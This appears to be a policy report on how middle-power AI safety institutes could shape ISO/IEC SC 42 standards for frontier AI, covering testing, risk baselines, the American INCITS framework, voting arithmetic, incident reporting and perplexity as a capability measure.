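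Testing is harder to standardise. The paper lists three problems with developers' assessments of their own models, and attributes two to a lack of scientific agreement. Small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and a test may understate what a model can do if testers give the model weaker tools than later users will have. A good score may also be weak evidence of what would happen outside the laboratory. A committee that wrote a particular biology test into a standard now might soon have to replace it.

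SC 42 could therefore start with the decisions around a test, by requiring frontier model developers to set thresholds before training, explain how each one relates to the likelihood and severity of harm, and specify what would make them stop. These requirements could stay the same as the tests improved. Members would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question.

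A standards committee could also define a shared baseline for assessing risk, which no developer can do alone. Many developers assess "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what already exists. If each one compares its model with a competitor's latest release, every model may appear to add only a little danger while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this effect and point out that developers have no shared baseline.

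### The case for concentrating on everyday harms

Most organisations that use AI do not build frontier models. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patients' records does not hold the model's weights and usually cannot test whether the model could help with a weapon. It can, however, check whether the summaries are accurate. NIST gives the example of a false summary that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

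Other everyday harms can be just as serious for the people affected. NIST cites a study that found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in datasets commonly used to train generative AI. It also reports that tools for making fake intimate images of real people have become a large online business. Standards writers can study these harms directly, while much of the evidence on catastrophic risk comes from laboratory tests and imagined scenarios.

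IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* suits this larger group of companies. It helps them test for five risks and decide whether an application has reached "baseline safety and reliability" before launch. A small company can act on that advice, but it would have no use for a requirement to defend model weights against a foreign intelligence service.

Frontier safety frameworks cannot replace standards for everyday uses of AI. A capability threshold does not show whether a bank's system treats loan applicants fairly, and *Open Problems* acknowledges that such thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. A country whose companies mainly buy and adapt foreign models has good reason to put more effort into standards for everyday use.

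Some of this work also helps against catastrophic risks. Access controls, incident plans and safeguards that users cannot easily get around help against both fraudsters and people seeking weapons. The institutes found that protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of their five categories, which matters for both kinds of misuse.

Success in reducing everyday harms is poor evidence that a model is safe from catastrophic ones, and reducing everyday harms can even increase catastrophic risk. If a developer makes its model more accurate in biology, the model gives fewer false answers to students and doctors. It also becomes more useful to someone trying to produce a pathogen, unless the developer strengthens its safeguards too. A reliability test would measure the gain in accuracy but not the added risk.

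## Could middle-power institutes bring frontier risks into the standards?

Middle-power institutes could help bring frontier risks into SC 42's documents, mainly by supplying test methods and commenting on other countries' drafts. But the standards project that addresses frontier AI most directly is American, and developers and the US government are settling other rules between themselves.

### The American project

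In June 2026 ANSI invited companies, government bodies, academics and civil society groups to help write a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS, which runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, is developing it as INCITS 594202x. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover the risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems pose to public safety and security, at every stage of risk management. The announcement lists advanced cyber and biological threats as examples but not loss of control, although the committee's chair, Rohit Israni, refers in it to "increasingly autonomous" systems.

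The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publicly supports the project. The framework will draw on the risk management processes that leading developers have published, according to the conference agenda in ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026). The Forum counts 12 major developers with published frontier safety frameworks. Drawing on these frameworks should make the American text more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but it could also carry over their weaknesses, such as thresholds with no clear link to the severity of harm.

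INCITS has not published a list of the people drafting the text. At a conference in Denver on 29 July, the panel on the project had speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, and the Forum's director moderated. Most officers of INCITS's AI committee come from industry. INCITS's *AI*, a committee page from around 2024, lists a chair from the firm CertientAI, a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft.

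The Denver discussion is the latest public sign of the project. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how someone might use a model to cause harm) could replace data that does not yet exist, and how to write standards that stay useful as the technology changes. ANSI's agenda called the framework "newly approved", which almost certainly refers to approval of the project, because ANSI had been recruiting participants only six weeks earlier. No draft appears to be public.

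ANSI's announcement does not mention SC 42, so there is no public plan to offer the framework to the international committee. But this would be easy, because INCITS's AI committee also prepares American positions for SC 42 and could submit its text through ANSI as the first draft of a new work item proposal.

### What SC 42 has under way

No approved SC 42 project is publicly known to be about frontier AI. The closest is a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, led by James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). SC 42's members have not yet voted on it, and its scope is not public. Gealy's other work suggests an interest in severe risks. SaferAI builds models of how frontier systems could make cyberattacks worse, and Gealy co-wrote the 2025 Oxford comparison of developers'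 frameworks with international standards.

Gealy also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the testing specification that Singapore proposed. Singapore may still have a project leader or a second editor, but it shares control of the wording with someone from a French organisation. The appointment is encouraging for small institutes because a non-profit with few staff now has a central role in both SC 42 projects closest to frontier testing.

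Another project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, will give guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems. It could mention weapons or cyberattacks, but auditors cannot enforce guidance. In the 2025 business plan of the committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The working groups review these plans every year, so a national body could press for an earlier start.

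### Three models for involving the institutes

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three groups of countries that could write frontier standards with the institutes' help. Fort rated each group on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others would accept them) and technical expertise.

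| Model | Participants | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | Ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Both countries, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive | The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

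Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Under the first model, their institutes would agree on standards for themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. The signatories have similar values and could move fast, but other countries, especially China, might reject rules made by a small group of mostly rich states. India did not sign, so this route would leave out one of the most active middle powers in SC 42.

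The second model has become harder to pursue since 2024. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its tasks now include assessing the AI of "adversary" countries. The US government's AI Action Plan, as quoted in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), calls for using standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". China and the United States can hardly build mutual trust through a negotiation that the United States treats mainly as a contest. The two countries still work in the same committee under the third model.

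Fort's ratings are judgements, and the low score for SC 42's expertise is open to question. Fort gave it because the national bodies are general standards organisations, but experts from companies, universities and government laboratories do the drafting. SC 42 probably does lack people who have tested models for dangerous capabilities, and institutes could add that experience.

The example for the third model, interpretability, is also awkward. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. NIST says it needs significant foundational work before anyone can standardise it, but considers terminology and testing methods ready and urgent. An institute with limited time should start with one of those two.

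### Are the institutes still left out?

Fort wrote in 2024 that the institutes had largely been left out of the SC 42 process, and that is still mostly true. Singapore has since used joint tests to support a successful proposal, which also cited Japan's red teaming guide. But no institute staff are publicly known to have helped draft an SC 42 text.

An AI institute can be close to standards work without doing it, as in the United States. NIST contributes to 14 SC 42 projects or series, including India's project on reliability and the documents on red teaming, and it provides the editor of a standard on reporting AI incidents. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory coordinates this work, while CAISI, which is also part of NIST, concentrates on evaluating models and on agreements with developers. The two do share an initiative on standards for AI agents, which began in February 2026.

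Singapore divides the work similarly between its institute and IMDA. A country may not need to turn its evaluators into standards specialists if another team in the same agency can take their results to the committee. Australia and India have yet to show such a link in practice.

### What the international network could supply

The closest thing to Fort's first model is the network of institutes that ran the joint tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy.

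The network's mandate is to improve the science of measuring and evaluating AI. It has no vote in SC 42, but it can supply methods that several governments have tried, along with evidence of where those methods fail. In the joint exercises, for example, automated judges often disagreed with human reviewers. This would support a rule requiring companies to check their automated scoring against human judgement and report how often the two disagree.

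Members could also agree on positions before a ballot. Nine of the ten are countries, and if all nine took part in SC 42 as participating members and supported a proposal, they could supply the five countries that must name experts. But with all 49 participating members voting, a proposal needs 33 yes votes, so the nine would need 24 more. They would also be four votes short of the 13 needed to block an International Standard. Each country's national body would have to agree to the shared position, and a mirror committee full of company employees may not follow its country's institute.

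The network could instead offer SC 42 a finished document, such as its July 2026 guidance on automated evaluation, for adoption as a Publicly Available Specification. There is no public sign that it plans to do so. Without red teaming, the guidance would also be an incomplete basis for testing a frontier model.

### Slow drafting and limited access

An SC 42 project has up to 36 months to reach the approval stage, while leading developers release new models every few months. A project begun in January 2027 could still be unfinished at the end of 2029. AI agents came into use in 2024 and 2025, but there were still no consensus standards for them in July 2026, according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026).

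NIST is trying to shorten the process with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input before a standards body starts work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a draft on documenting datasets and models that was open for comment until 16 September. NIST plans to revise it and then offer it to a standards body. A thorough first draft could save months of argument in a working group, but the saving is unproven because the preparation also takes time. A second zero draft, on testing, was an outline in September 2025 and a published draft by July 2026, and it has not yet entered the formal process.

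A better answer is to put only the lasting requirements in the standard, such as setting thresholds before training, and leave the tests to the institutes, which could publish a list of current tests and revise it several times a year. The list would lack the authority of an ISO/IEC document, but it would be free to read. Fort points out that ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, which limits who benefits from them.

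Access to models is a harder problem. An institute that sees a model only after its release cannot check beforehand whether the developer should release it. Some institutes have agreed earlier access with developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). Australia's institute also has agreements with frontier developers on safety and security, though the public description of these agreements includes no promise of early access to models.

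A state without such agreements can still develop test methods on models whose weights anyone can download, as Singapore did with Gemma 2. This is enough to find out whether a scoring guide works or a translation is misleading, but it is less useful for dangerous capabilities that only the newest closed models have. An institute in the network with early access could try out a method that another member designed, but its contract with the developer may stop it from sharing the results.

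### Rival states, company experts and small staffs

Rivals find it difficult to agree on any question that touches national security. The United States and China would both have to accept, or at least not defeat, a standard specifying when their leading companies must stop. Even friendly states disagree, as when Australia objected to two of India's proposals. NIST's presentation encourages Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work", and other countries can organise in the same way.

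The committee has published 40 documents, so it does reach agreement on less sensitive matters. States give up much less by accepting a standard on how to record a test or report an incident than by accepting a limit on capability. Fort chose an incident plan as a suitable subject for the United States and China. SC 42 members could also settle for a Technical Specification, which a quarter of the votes cannot block.

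Company experts are likely to outnumber institute staff in any project on frontier AI. This is partly unavoidable, because developers know the most about their own models, but they also benefit from a standard they already meet. An institute can help most by bringing results that a company has no reason to collect, such as a comparison of several developers' models on the same test. Gealy's several posts suggest that one well-placed expert can matter more than a large delegation.

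Industry has already shown how to work frontier concerns into a general text. When NIST asked for comments on its outline for a testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) standard, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argued that harms from advanced models in biology and cybersecurity could be fast, large and irreversible. It therefore asked for the draft to deal more clearly with the difficulty of specifying such models' capabilities and risks. Even a small institute can write comments like these, because they take a few people a few weeks.

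Small staffs cannot follow all 61 of SC 42's active projects. An institute would do better to choose one or two and send the same person for years. The network could divide the subjects among its members, with one following incident reporting and another red teaming. This would save effort but make each project depend on one government's funding and interest.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

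If countries or companies ever agreed to limit how capable a model may be, they would need a way to measure capability. Perplexity, a common statistic for language models, is one candidate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

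perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and models below it would need stronger safeguards.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be an incomplete measure of its capability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can make it much better at a task without a matching improvement in how well it predicts ordinary text. A developer could also game the measure by training a model to predict the test passages badly without making it less capable at anything else.

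A standards committee could not fix these weaknesses by voting. But if companies adopted perplexity, they would need common rules for calculating it. Suppose two models each assign a short phrase a probability of one in 16. One model splits the phrase into two tokens and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into four tokens and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the phrase no better. Companies would have to agree on the unit of text, the test passages and a way to keep those passages out of the training data.

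Standards bodies routinely agree on such details when they write measurement standards, and an institute could do this work without seeing a model's weights. For instance, it could keep a set of test passages secret and publish the scores.

### Rules agreed outside the standards bodies

The US government has been making rules for frontier AI directly with companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. In October the White House issued a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some of the leading AI companies, which *The Joint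 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. These agreements were reached much faster than an ISO/IEC standard could be, but other countries had no vote on them and could not comment on the unreleased testing framework.

India has tried a similar route. At its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which cover data insights and evaluations in many languages. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed them but said they did not yet address how developers assess risks before deployment or make safety decisions, according to Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*.

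### What middle powers could contribute

Middle powers have four realistic ways to bring frontier risks into SC 42's work. Each has some precedent, but none that deals specifically with catastrophic risk.

| Contribution | Closest precedent | What is missing for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and tests of agents |
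| Terminology | Canada's 2024 plan to coordinate SC 42's terms | Agreed definitions of terms such as "capability threshold" |
| Reporting formats | ISO/IEC 25870 on incidents, with an American editor | A middle power leading the work, and fields for severe incidents |
| Comments and votes on a US text | Ordinary SC 42 ballots | A US frontier proposal to vote on |

Test methods have the best precedent because Singapore has already taken one from joint exercises to an approved project. The specification for that project covers only attacks through prompts, but within that scope it could include an example of a red teaming exercise on cyber misuse. A fuller method for testing dangerous capabilities would probably need its own project.

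Terminology is less visible but affects every later document. SC 42 is already amending ISO/IEC 22989 to cover generative AI, and the standard is due for review in 2027. If countries define "frontier AI" by the computing power used in training, a small model with dangerous skills could fall outside every rule that uses the term. An institute that has tested such models can explain why the definition should refer to what a model can do.

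The incident standard is at an early enough stage to change. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* lists ISO/IEC 25870 at stage 20.00, with a working group's draft ready. Institutes could propose fields for whether the model was still unreleased, which safeguard failed and whether the event was a near miss. They should limit the standard to incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum warns against confusing with information sharing and incident response. A common form helps mainly with reporting, and it would not oblige a developer to report anything.

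If the United States brings its framework to SC 42, the most important contribution middle powers make could be their vote on it. At least four other countries would have to name experts before the project could start. Middle powers could offer those experts and ask for changes to the outline in return, such as a requirement to link each capability threshold to a level of harm. They would have the most influence before the ballot opened, while the Americans were still looking for support. Once the draft reached the enquiry stage, they could stop it only by gathering enough votes against it.
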